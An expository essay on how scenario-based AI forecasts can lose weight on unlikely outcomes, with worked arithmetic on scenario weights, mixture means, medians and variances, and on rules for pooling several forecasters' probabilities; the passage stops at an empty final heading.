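# Scenario-based AI forecasting and the weight given to unlikely outcomes

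## How scenarios are used to forecast AI, and where unlikely outcomes can be lost

In scenario-based forecasting, someone describes a few courses that events might take and then asks what would follow from each. In work on artificial intelligence (AI), the scenarios usually describe how fast the technology improves by some date, often 2030, under names such as slow, moderate and rapid progress. Forecasters then mostly try to predict how each scenario would affect other things, such as economic growth, jobs and the chance of a catastrophe. Governments, economists and AI researchers all use the method, but in different ways.

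The futures that would matter most are often ones that few people expect. Forecasters take several steps to turn a list of possible futures into a prediction, and an outcome with a 10 percent chance can be dropped along the way even though nobody decided it was impossible.

### Scenarios and probability forecasts

A scenario is a named description of a future, or class of futures, that people use as a basis for further forecasts. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines scenarios as structured narratives that explore a range of plausible futures, and adds that they are not predictions. A probability forecast assigns a probability to a statement that will turn out true or false, such as a 20 percent chance that unemployment in some country exceeds 10 percent in 2030. Given enough such forecasts, anyone can check later whether the events with a 20 percent chance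 happened about a fifth of the time. Nobody can check a scenario this way, because its writers have not said how likely it is.

Assigning a probability to a scenario after it has been written is harder than it looks. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019), a survey of how planners use scenarios in climate, energy and law, gives the example of an energy scenario that specifies the price of electricity year by year. The real price will almost certainly not follow that exact path, so a probability for the path is close to meaningless. The same holds for any single trajectory of AI progress. A probability makes sense only if the scenario represents many similar trajectories, and someone then has to decide which trajectories belong to it.

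Published AI scenarios come in three formats. One is the single detailed story. The best-known example is AI 2027, a 2025 narrative in which a burst of very fast AI progress begins in 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out specifics is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. If a story has ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent.

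Another format is a set of contrasting scenarios without probabilities. The Government Office for Science offers five, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and treats their likelihood as out of scope. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, also assigns no probabilities to its four classes of scenario, which range from stalled to accelerating progress. Choosing the scenarios can involve discarding many others. For its earlier set, from 2023, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. Tests for coherence left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Those criteria are sensible for an exercise meant to stretch policymakers' thinking, but they do not make the five scenarios a fair sample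 of what might happen.

The third format is a set of scenarios with a probability for each. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups to estimate the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The economists' average answers were 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent, respectively. With the other two formats, readers have to supply their own probabilities before they can calculate anything.

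### From scenarios to a forecast

A scenario set is the list of scenarios in a forecasting exercise, whether or not it covers every possibility. A scenario weight is the probability that a forecaster assigns to one scenario in the set. A downstream forecast is a prediction about something that depends on which scenario occurs, such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP).

A downstream forecast can be conditional or unconditional. A conditional forecast assumes that a given scenario occurs, as in "if AI progress is rapid, growth will be 4 percent". An unconditional forecast is the forecaster's overall prediction, with no scenario assumed. It still reflects everything the forecaster believes about AI, as well as trade, demography and other factors, which is why Karger and colleagues also call it "all-things-considered".

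The law of total probability connects these quantities. In words: to find the probability of an event, multiply each scenario's weight by the probability of the event in that scenario, and add up the products. In symbols, with E for the event, S₁ to Sₙ for the scenarios, and a vertical bar for "given":

P(E) = P(S₁) × P(E | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(E | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(E | Sₙ)

The result is the implied forecast, the overall prediction to which a forecaster's own weights and conditional forecasts commit them.

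Take an invented case. A forecaster wants to know whether unemployment in some country will exceed 10 percent in 2030. She gives slow AI progress a weight of 50 percent, moderate progress 40 percent and rapid progress 10 percent. She thinks that the chance of such high unemployment is 2 percent if progress is slow, 5 percent if it is moderate and 60 percent if it is rapid. Her implied forecast is

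0.50 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.09,

or 9 percent. Six of those nine percentage points come from the scenario that she considers least likely.

The law holds only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive, so that no two can both occur, and exhaustive, so that one of them must. Many published sets fail one or both conditions. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of its five scenarios, or to pass from one into another, so a reader who applied the law to that set would count some futures twice and leave others out. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that the probabilities are ill-defined if the set is not exhaustive, and they mention a "something else" scenario as a possible remedy. This catch-all makes the weights add up to 100 percent, but the forecaster must then estimate how likely high unemployment would be in a future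 that nobody has described. If the catch-all has a weight of 15 percent and she has no idea what would happen in it, her overall estimate could vary by 15 percentage points.

Karger and colleagues handled this through the wording of the question. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the "best overall match" to the true state of AI. Some scenario has to match best, so the three probabilities can cover every outcome. But each label then covers a wide range of trajectories. A world in which AI progress stopped altogether would presumably count as slow, and one far beyond the rapid description would count as rapid. A conditional forecast therefore depends on which trajectory the respondent has in mind.

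### Four points at which an unlikely trajectory can lose weight

An unlikely trajectory may be missing from the scenario set. If the forecaster in the invented case had never listed rapid progress, and had scaled up her other two weights to fill the gap, her forecast of high unemployment would have been about 3 percent instead of 9. Undramatic trajectories can be missing too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) largely assume that investment and improvement in AI will continue. They acknowledge that a new "AI winter", a long stagnation, remains plausible and would change the strategic picture, but say they do not develop that scenario in detail. Because they disclose the omission, a reader can add the trajectory back. As Wheatcroft and colleagues observe, writers who silently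 leave out a trajectory because it seemed too unlikely have already judged its probability, even if their scenario set contains no numbers.

Forecasters can also list a trajectory but give it too low a weight. If the forecaster had put rapid progress at 2 percent instead of 10, and spread the other 8 points proportionally over slow and moderate progress, she would have arrived at 4.5 percent. This loss is the hardest of the four to detect, because nobody can observe the correct weight, but forecasters' revisions can hint at it. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. In effect, the estimated chance of such machines by 2047 rose from below one half to one half. That year may have brought enough new evidence to justify the change,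 or the earlier weight on early arrival may have been too low. The revision alone does not show which, and Sarma and colleagues also report that the wording of the question can by itself move such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

Even with a complete set of scenarios and good weights, a planner can lose the unlikely trajectories by basing the downstream forecast on the most likely scenario alone. That scenario is called the modal scenario, and forecasting as if it were certain is single-scenario reasoning. In the invented case, this gives a forecast of 2 percent, the figure for slow progress. *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on planning without knowing when powerful AI will arrive, has a real example. It takes a probability distribution published by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, for when AI will equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and divides it by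 US presidential term. The current term gets 28 percent, the next one 35 percent, the one after that 13 percent, and all later terms the remaining 24 percent. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65 percent chance of preparing for the wrong term.

AI 2027 is easy to read this way. At publication, 2027 was the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median had already moved to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, another co-author advised readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", roughly one faster than four out of five of the futures he considered. A reader who took 2027 as the team's prediction would have overlooked all the slower trajectories, which together had most of the probability.

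Unlikely outcomes can also be lost at the last step, when someone combines several forecasts or picks a headline figure. Suppose that five forecasters put the chance of high unemployment at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 33 percent. The mean is 9 percent and the median is 3 percent, so the dissenter's view visibly affects the mean but not the median. Whether it should affect the result depends on what the dissenter knows. A headline figure can hide unlikely outcomes even when no forecaster dissents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the economists' survey for general readers, gives a median unconditional forecast for US growth of 2.5 percent a year, close to recent experience. It also reports the 14 percent weight on rapid progress and, for that case, the economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050, which runs from 1 to 7 percent. These figures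 are consistent, because a median gives the middle of a distribution and very little information about its ends. Anyone who repeats only the 2.5 percent leaves out both the chance of rapid progress and the range of growth that could follow.

Distinguishing these four matters because they need different fixes. For example, a better method of averaging cannot restore a scenario that nobody listed, and a longer list does not help a planner who reads only the most likely entry.

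### When the loss matters

The difference between 3 percent and 9 percent matters when most of the harm at stake in a decision would come from the unlikely outcome, though for many purposes it is unimportant. Suppose the government in the invented example could spend £1 billion on preparations that would avert £20 billion of damage if unemployment passed 10 percent. The spending is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of that event is above 5 percent. At 9 percent, the expected saving is £1.8 billion, so the preparations are worth buying. At 4.5, 3 or 2 percent they are not, so any of the four losses would reverse the decision. If the preparations averted only £1.5 billion of damage, the chance would have to exceed two thirds, and the preparations would not be worth buying at any of these figures.

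Forethought gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but changes nothing because experts also consider it credible that it will not erupt. Some planners would advise the mayor to prepare without arguing over the percentage. Sarma and colleagues lean towards this approach, and note that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, or for an attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they think it unlikely. This keeps unlikely outcomes from being forgotten, but budgets are finite, and a planner who has to choose between preparing for two unlikely disasters still needs to ask how likely each one is.

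A low weight is not necessarily an error. Scenarios with a well-founded weight of 10 percent will fail to occur about nine times out of ten, and a single occurrence does not show that the 10 percent was wrong. The weight may also be low because people expect somebody to act. The Government Office for Science wrote its scenarios on the assumption that the UK government does not intervene, so a grim scenario among them could be both a fair warning and an unlikely outcome if the warning prompts the government to intervene. It is an error when the final forecast or decision gives a scenario more or less weight than the evidence supports. An example of too much weight comes from emergency planning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recalls that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios of FEMA, the US emergency management agency, concerned terrorism, which skewed the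 resulting list of capabilities towards that threat and away from others.

Probability theory can establish what a given procedure does to a small weight. Laboratory experiments and the economists' survey provide evidence about what people do when they reason from several possible futures. Published scenarios and forecasts whose outcomes are now known provide a check on what forecasters do in practice. Scenario planners and climate researchers have argued for decades over whether to assign probabilities at all, and their experience is evidence about which methods of eliciting weights are worth using.

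## The arithmetic of deriving one forecast from several scenarios

Suppose a forecaster wants a single figure for a country's annual economic growth over the next five years. She expects growth of 2 percent if AI progress is slow, 3 percent if it is moderate and 20 percent if it is rapid, and she gives these scenarios weights of 0.40, 0.46 and 0.14. The weights are close to the average weights that economists gave in a survey by Karger and colleagues. The 20 percent figure is invented and far above every group's median forecast in that survey, but a wide gap between scenarios makes the arithmetic easier to see.

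Her beliefs form a mixture distribution, which is what results from drawing a scenario by its weight and then drawing an outcome from within that scenario. Here each scenario contains only one outcome. A real forecaster would have a range for each, and would combine the ranges with the law of total probability. For any level of growth x, the chance that growth will be x or less is

F(x) = p₁ × F₁(x) + p₂ × F₂(x) + … + pₙ × Fₙ(x)

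where p₁ is the weight of the first scenario and F₁(x) is the chance of growth of x or less if that scenario occurs. A coherent derivation therefore needs a distribution for every scenario as well as a weight. The overall mean, median and percentiles all follow from F.

Forecasters seldom write down that much. The staff of the US Federal Reserve, for example, attach alternative scenarios to their baseline forecast. In December 2007, when a recession began, they gave a 70 percent interval for growth in the baseline but only a single figure for each alternative, according to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026). Anyone combining those scenarios has to supply the missing spread. One convenient way is to shift the baseline distribution up or down. *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis* (2026), which combines the staff's scenarios from December 2020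 into one forecast of growth in 2021, describes the alternatives as typically being shifts of this kind. A shift leaves the uncertainty the same in every scenario, which would be a poor assumption for AI. In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, Karger and colleagues found a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.98 percentage points under rapid progress and 1.36 points under slow or moderate progress.

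### What leaving out a scenario does to the mean

The mean of a mixture is the weighted sum of the scenario means:

0.40 × 2 + 0.46 × 3 + 0.14 × 20 = 0.80 + 1.38 + 2.80 = 4.98 percent.

The forecaster's mean is 5 percent growth, but none of her scenarios has growth near that figure, so she can be sure that growth will not equal the mean. The mean is still useful in calculations.

Now suppose she drops the rapid scenario and rescales the other two weights to add up to 1. Slow progress gets 0.40 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.47, moderate progress gets about 0.53, and the mean falls to 2.53 percent.

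The size of this error follows from a short derivation. Write r for the dropped scenario, p_r for its weight, m_r for its mean, and m_rest for the mean of the remaining scenarios after rescaling. The full mean is

m = p_r × m_r + (1 − p_r) × m_rest

and subtracting m_rest from both sides gives

m − m_rest = p_r × (m_r − m_rest).

The error from omitting a scenario is its weight times the gap between its mean and the combined mean of the other scenarios. In the example this is 0.14 × (20 − 2.53), or 2.45 points. If the forecaster keeps the scenario but lowers its weight, the same formula applies with the reduction in weight in place of p_r. Cutting rapid progress from 14 percent to 5 percent would lower the mean by 1.57 points.

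The effect of omitting a scenario therefore depends on its growth rate as well as its weight. If growth under rapid progress were 3.3 percent, the economists' median forecast for the years to 2030, dropping that scenario would lower the overall mean by only about 0.1 percentage points. If growth were 20 percent, dropping it would halve the overall mean.

The gap also depends on which quantity someone is forecasting. Two of the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, one with stronger demand and exports and the other with faster growth in the economy's capacity, had identical projections for growth one year ahead. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* leaves one of them out of its analysis of growth, which doesn't change the growth forecast as long as the other takes over its weight. But the two scenarios differ on inflation, unemployment and interest rates, so omitting one could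 distort a forecast of any of those. Likewise, an AI scenario could have little effect on a forecast of growth but a large effect on a forecast of the chance of a catastrophe.

The sign of the gap determines the direction of the error, so leaving out a boom makes the forecast too low and leaving out a slump makes it too high. When both are left out, the errors can cancel. Suppose the forecaster's 14 percent had been split evenly between growth of 20 percent and a collapse of 15 percent a year. The mean of those two cases is 2.5 percent, almost the same as the mean of the slow and moderate scenarios. Dropping the two extreme cases would therefore barely change her overall mean, even though it would leave no extreme outcomes on her list.

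### Why the median may stay the same

The median is the value at which the running total of probability, counted from the lowest outcome up, first reaches one half. In the example, the total is 0.40 at 2 percent growth and 0.86 at 3 percent, so the median is 3 percent. After the forecaster drops the rapid scenario, the total at 2 percent growth rises to 0.47, which is still below one half, so the median remains 3 percent.

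| Summary of the growth forecast (percent) | All three scenarios | Rapid scenario dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.98 | 2.53 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Mode (likeliest value) | 3 | 3 |
| 90th percentile | 20 | 3 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 6.08 | 0.50 |

The median would also be 3 percent if growth under rapid progress were 4 percent or 400 percent, because it depends on how much probability lies above it, not how far above. A forecaster's median of 3 percent, close to recent experience, therefore does not show whether she ignored the unlikely case or gave it the weight she said she would. To find out, a reader needs another figure, such as her 90th percentile or the probability she gives to growth above 10 percent.

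Dropping the rapid scenario can sometimes change the median. If slow progress had a weight of 0.45 and moderate progress 0.41, the weight on slow progress would rise to 0.52 and the median would fall to 2 percent. The median does not jump like this when outcomes vary smoothly. If all the rapid outcomes lie above all the others, removing the top 14 percent and rescaling makes the original 43rd percentile the new median, because half of 0.86 is 0.43. In most growth forecasts, the 43rd and 50th percentiles are close together. But the new 90th percentile would be the original 77th, which can be very far below the original 90th in a skewed distribution.

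### Averaging medians

The overall mean is the average of the scenario means, weighted by each scenario's probability, but medians generally can't be combined this way. This causes trouble because surveys often ask for medians. In the example, each scenario has only one outcome, so that outcome is its median. The weighted average of these conditional medians is 4.98 percent, but the median of the mixture is 3 percent. A forecaster who reported a median of 3 percent would be coherent, but anyone who checked her answer by averaging her conditional medians would wrongly think it was almost two points too low.

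Karger and colleagues ran a check of this type. They multiplied each respondent's conditional medians by the scenario weights, added the results, and compared the total with the unconditional forecast, under what they call "a mild assumption that mean and median are equal". The assumption probably is mild for most of the growth forecasts in their survey, since the conditional medians lie within a point or two of one another. It fails when the forecast for an unlikely scenario is very different from the others, which is when the check would be most useful. They also used a very high threshold, flagging an answer only if the difference was more than five times the unconditional forecast. With an unconditional forecast of 3 percent, the implied forecast would have had to exceed 18 percent. Both the coherent forecaster and one who had forgotten about rapid progress would have passed.

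Another of their checks, which needs no such assumption, is that the unconditional forecast must lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts. This holds for medians as well as means, because at any value below the lowest conditional median, every scenario has less than half its probability at or below that value, and so does the mixture. A forecast outside the range is a contradiction, and this was the only violation for which the researchers excluded unrevised answers. But the check cannot detect a neglected scenario either, because someone who ignores rapid progress will give a figure between her slow and moderate forecasts, which is within the permitted range.

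### What a scenario weight implies about spread

A forecaster's overall uncertainty gives more to check against. The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. For a mixture, the law of total variance splits it into two parts. With σ_s for the standard deviation within scenario s, and Σ for a sum over all scenarios, the law is

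Var = Σ p_s × σ_s² + Σ p_s × (m_s − m)².

The first sum is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which scenario will occur. The second comes from the differences between scenarios. The example has no uncertainty within scenarios, so the second sum is the whole variance of 36.9, and 31.6 of that comes from the rapid progress scenario.

For one scenario r set against all the rest, the second sum simplifies to

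p_r × (1 − p_r) × (m_r − m_rest)²

which is 0.14 × 0.86 × 17.47², or about 36.7. This is a minimum. A forecaster who stands by her 14 percent, and by the gap of 17.47 points, cannot have an overall standard deviation below 6.06 points, however sure she is of what would happen in each scenario. Suppose she nevertheless draws an overall distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. Something has to give. If the gap is right, the narrow distribution leaves room for a weight of at most 1.3 percent on rapid progress. In effect she has given the scenario 14 percent when asked about it by name, and a tenth of that when asked about growth.

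Karger and colleagues applied this reasoning to their respondents' answers. For some questions, they had asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, both unconditionally and for the rapid scenario. They fitted a distribution to each set of three percentiles, using a normal distribution for GDP growth, and calculated its mean and variance. From these and the weight each respondent gave the rapid scenario, they calculated the implied variance for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. This variance was negative, which is impossible, for 11 to 21 percent of the economists' distributions, depending on the question.

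A negative variance means that the fitted distributions and the stated weight cannot all be right. As the researchers acknowledge, it does not prove that the respondent was confused, because the curve may fit badly. A normal distribution is symmetric, but the coherent forecaster in the example has a 10th percentile of 2, a median of 3 and a 90th percentile of 20. Any symmetric curve through the middle of those numbers will misstate her mean, her variance or both.

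A cruder test uses the percentiles directly, without fitting curves. Only 10 percent of the overall probability lies above the overall 90th percentile. If rapid progress has a weight of 14 percent, then at most 10/14, or 71 percent, of the rapid outcomes can lie above that point, and at least 29 percent must lie at or below it. The overall 90th percentile therefore cannot be lower than the 29th percentile of the rapid scenario. In the example, the overall 90th percentile has to be 20 percent growth, and a figure of 5 percent would contradict the stated weight whatever the shape of the curves.

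Passing either test is weak evidence when the scenarios overlap. In the economists' pooled forecasts of growth to 2030, differences between scenarios account for only about 5 percent of the total variance, and leaving out the rapid-progress scenario would reduce the standard deviation from 1.49 to 1.36 points. A respondent could ignore that scenario completely and still have a distribution wide enough to pass.

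### Stories built from the likeliest next step

Writers of detailed scenarios often work forwards, choosing the most likely next event at each step. If a story has three steps, and each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole path has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent. The chance of exactly one departure from the story is higher, at 44 percent, but it is split among three different paths. Writers should therefore expect a departure, even though no single alternative path is as likely as the original story.

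A writer who works forwards, choosing the most likely event at each step, can also miss the most likely path. Suppose event A has a 60 percent chance of happening next and event B has a 40 percent chance. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each full path through A has a 20 percent chance. After B, one continuation has a 90 percent chance, so that full path has a 36 percent chance. The writer would choose A at the first step and miss the 36 percent path through B.

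Stories of this kind tend to have too few rare events. If a major technical breakthrough has a 10 percent chance in any given month, "no breakthrough" is the most likely entry for every month, so the story of a full year has none, even though the chance of at least one is 72 percent. A sensible writer will notice this and add a breakthrough, but she then breaks the rule of choosing the most likely entry, and has to pick a month and a type of breakthrough that are each unlikely.

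A scenario that assumes the most likely delay at every step tends to be too early, because delays are usually lopsided. A project can finish a little early or very late. Suppose a technology requires three advances in a row, and each takes one year with probability 0.60, two years with probability 0.25 and six years with probability 0.15. The scenario would allow one year for each advance and reach the technology in three years. The average delay for each step is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 6 = 2 years, so the expected total is six years. If the delays are independent, the most likely total is four years, the median is five, and the chance of finishing in three is 22 percent.

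Three quarters of the error comes from the occasional six-year delay, and the rest from the two-year one. The story includes neither delay because neither is the most likely outcome at any step. If the delays were distributed symmetrically, adding up the most likely values would give the right expected total. If steps were more prone to sudden shortcuts than to long delays, the story would be too slow. Because of the same asymmetry, a forecaster's most likely year for an advance, such as the year in the title of AI 2027, can come before her median year.

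### Which number to report

People who ask for a forecast often do not say which feature of the distribution they want. Some forecasters then give their mean and others their median or mode, and the person collecting the answers cannot tell which, according to earlier work by Engelberg, Manski and Williams quoted in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009). Gneiting argues that forecasts should be full distributions, and that anyone who needs a single number should either name the feature they want or announce in advance how they will score the answers.

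The best forecast to report depends on how errors are penalised. The mean minimises the expected squared error, while the median minimises the expected absolute error. Gneiting simulated forecasts of a volatile asset's value and compared a statistician, who knew the process and always reported the true mean, with a pessimist, who reported 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

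Similarly, in the growth example, the coherent mean of 4.98 percent has an expected absolute error of 4.2 points. A forecaster who left out rapid progress and reported 2.53 percent would have an expected error of only 2.9 points, and would look better. Under squared error, the coherent mean does better, with an expected error of 36.9 against 42.9 for the incomplete one. An organisation that asks for means and then grades them by absolute error therefore encourages its forecasters to leave out unlikely scenarios.

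The mean is the right figure when costs or benefits rise in proportion to the quantity, or when someone will use the forecast in a further sum. It must be the mean of the quantity the decision depends on. A finance ministry that cares about the size of the economy in five years should average the size, not the growth rate. In the example, the average size is 1.32 times today's, but growth at the average rate of 4.98 percent a year would give only 1.28 times. The average size is higher because compounding gives the rapid scenario more weight.

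The median suits a reader who wants a typical outcome, or a value that the actual outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. It is often the only usable summary for dates, because a forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance that some technology never arrives has no finite mean arrival date but still has a median one.

The mode has the narrowest use. It is the right answer when only an exact hit counts, as when an organisation can write up one scenario and wants the most likely one. But the mode depends on how the forecaster divides up the scenarios. If she split moderate progress into two versions with a weight of 0.23 each, slow progress would become the modal scenario, although her beliefs about growth would not have changed. The mode of a continuous quantity, such as growth, is also hard to check afterwards. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) reports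 that in general no penalty exists that a forecaster can minimise only by stating her true mode. This problem does not arise with a short list of named scenarios, because one can count how often the scenario rated most likely occurred.

If most of the harm lies at one end of the distribution, a decision-maker needs to see that end, either in the full distribution or as a percentile. For example, an electricity planner has to build for future demand, which we assume for simplicity grows as fast as the economy. Each point of growth she fails to provide for costs her nine times as much as each point of idle capacity, so she should build for the 90th percentile and accept a one in ten chance of a shortfall. She builds for 20 percent growth if the forecast includes all three scenarios, but for only 3 percent if it omits the rapid one, even though the median is the same in both cases.

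## How combining forecasters raises or lowers the weight on unlikely outcomes

The organisers of a survey or forecasting tournament collect probabilities from many people and then have to combine them into one. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of some AI-related disaster by 2030 at 0.1, 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 percent. The combined forecast could be 5 percent or about one in 9,000, depending on which standard rule the organisers use.

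### Four rules applied to the same five forecasts

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

where p₁ is the first forecaster's probability, w₁ is the weight on her forecast, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights this is the ordinary mean, here 26.2 ÷ 5 = 5.24 percent. The highest forecast alone contributes 4 of those 5.24 points.

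The median is the middle answer, 1 percent.

The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. For a yes/no event it uses odds, which are the probability divided by its complement, o = p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 20 percent is odds of 0.25. The rule is

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

and with equal weights the result is the geometric mean of the odds. In the example this is the fifth root of 0.001001 × 0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25, or about 0.0106, which is a probability of 1.05 percent. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the same rule also goes by the name of averaging log odds.

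Extremizing is a further step after pooling. It raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1, which moves the forecast further from 50 percent. In terms of probability, a pooled forecast p becomes

t(p) = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 2, the pooled odds of 0.0106 are squared to 0.00011, a probability of 0.011 percent. Organisers can extremize the result of any pooling rule. For example, squaring the odds implied by the mean probability would lower that probability from 5.24 to 0.30 percent.

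| Rule | Original five forecasts | One 0.1% changed to 0 | The 20% changed to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.24% | 5.22% | 13.24% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.05% | 0 | 1.49% |
| Geometric mean of odds, squared | 0.011% | 0 | 0.023% |

The government in the earlier example, whose threshold for paying was a 5 percent chance of the damage, would pay under the mean but not under any of the other rules.

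The zeros in the table come from a weakness of the logarithmic pool. The pool multiplies the forecasters' odds together, so a single forecast of zero makes the result zero, however small that forecaster's weight and even if the other four all said 99 percent. Similarly, a single forecast of 100 percent forces the result to 100 percent. If one person says 0 percent and another says 100 percent, the result is undefined.

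A single zero should make the pooled forecast zero if the forecaster knows that the event is impossible, but in a survey the forecaster could just as well have rounded down. Organisers can replace zeros with a small positive number, but the result then depends on the number they pick. In the example, changing the zero to 0.01 percent gives a pooled forecast of 0.66 percent, and changing it to one in a million gives 0.27 percent. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities and then extremizing the average.

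### Careless answers and informed minorities

Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of an event whose true chance is 0.1 percent. Ninety-five answer "0.1 percent", and five answer "50 percent" without thinking. The median is 0.1 percent, but the mean is about 2.6 percent, 26 times the true chance. A larger sample would not fix the mean if the same fraction of people answered carelessly.

Baron and colleagues show that honest errors don't cancel when small probabilities are averaged, because there is far more room above a small probability than below it. Even if a forecaster is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors on the high side can be much larger. If the best estimate is 1 percent, and half the forecasters give odds ten times too high while the other half give odds ten times too low, their answers are 9.2 and 0.1 percent. The linear pool, which is the mean of these probabilities,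 gives 4.6 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1 percent. So if the disagreement is only noise, the linear pool exaggerates unlikely events.

Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 people have seen good evidence of a flaw in a safety system and put the chance of an accident at 20 percent. The other 60 know nothing about the flaw and say 0.1 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, and would be the same if the informed people had said 90 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.9 percent, and the mean gives 8.1 percent. All three are too low, since anybody who knew about the flaw would say 20 percent, but the mean is the closest.

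The organisers cannot tell from the numbers alone which of these situations they are in. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers, is a compromise. Dropping the highest and lowest of the original five forecasts gives a mean of 2.03 percent. This protects against a typing error, but it also discards the 20 percent forecast, even if the person who gave it was the only one who had researched the question. Asking forecasters with extreme answers for their reasons would be better, but that is rarely practical in a large anonymous survey.

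### The case for and against the geometric mean of odds

People who distrust the mean often recommend the geometric mean of odds instead of the median. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against this with the example of a reader who knows nothing about a subject and hears one expert say 1 percent and another say 10. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2 percent, and the essay argues for the average, 5.5 percent. If the reader thinks that one of the experts has the right probability and has no idea which, the law of total probability supports the average, since half of 1 percent plus half of 10 percent is 5.5 percent.

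One argument against the mean is that it hardly responds to differences between very small probabilities. If the two forecasters who said 0.1 percent had said one in a million, the mean of the original five forecasts would fall only from 5.24 to 5.20 percent, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.05 to 0.07 percent. The geometric mean's sensitivity is an advantage if those two forecasters have strong evidence that the disaster will not happen. But few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, and if the two are guessing, their guesses will still have a large effect on the geometric mean. Baron and colleagues report that averaging log odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities in their data, and add that this may depend on how precise forecasters are when they give extreme answers.

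A more theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 1 and 20 percent, and then both see evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Their new probabilities are 9.2 and 71.4 percent, with an arithmetic mean of 40 percent. Averaging the original forecasts first gives 10.5 percent, which the evidence raises to 54 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 33 percent in either order.

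A defender of the linear pool might reply that this objection is less decisive than it looks, because the weights should have changed too. The second forecaster gave the evidence a higher probability than the first did, so her weight should rise from 50 to 72 percent. With that correction, the linear pool also gives 54 percent, whether the pooling comes before or after the update.

This dispute is partly about why the forecasters disagree. According to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), linear pooling works better when forecasters have redundant information, and logarithmic pooling works better when their sources are independent. AI forecasters don't fit either description well, because they read many of the same papers, but an engineer at an AI company and a labour economist also know different things.

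### Pooling a set of scenarios

A logarithmic pool can also combine probabilities for several scenarios. For each scenario, the organisers raise each forecaster's probability to a power set by that forecaster's weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1 across the scenarios. The combined probability of an unlikely scenario therefore depends on how the organisers divided the other outcomes into scenarios.

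Suppose that one forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress weights of 89, 10 and 1 percent, and another gives 10, 70 and 20 percent. The logarithmic pool puts rapid progress at 7.4 percent. If the organisers merge slow and moderate progress into a single "not rapid" scenario before pooling, the pooled figure falls to 4.8 percent, although neither forecaster has changed her estimate of rapid progress. The linear pool gives 10.5 percent in both cases.

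The median weights for a set of scenarios may not add up to 100 percent. If three forecasters are weighing three scenarios, and each gives 80 percent to a different one and 10 percent to each of the other two, every scenario has a median weight of 10 percent and the total is 30 percent. The organisers can rescale these figures to total 100 percent, but they will no longer be the medians of the forecasters' weights.

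Even with the linear pool, an unlikely scenario can lose influence if the organisers average the weights and the conditional forecasts separately. For example, one forecaster might give rapid progress a weight of 2 percent and put the chance of high unemployment in that case at 10 percent, while another gives 20 and 90 percent. If both rule out high unemployment in every other scenario, their overall forecasts for it are 0.2 and 18 percent, which average 9.1 percent. Multiplying the average weight of 11 percent by the average conditional forecast of 50 percent gives only 5.5 percent.

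The difference arises because the person who expects rapid progress also expects it to do more damage. A table of averages for each scenario does not show this. The organisers can avoid the error by calculating each person's implied forecast before pooling, but the same people must then answer both kinds of question.

### Extremizing and what forecasters don't share

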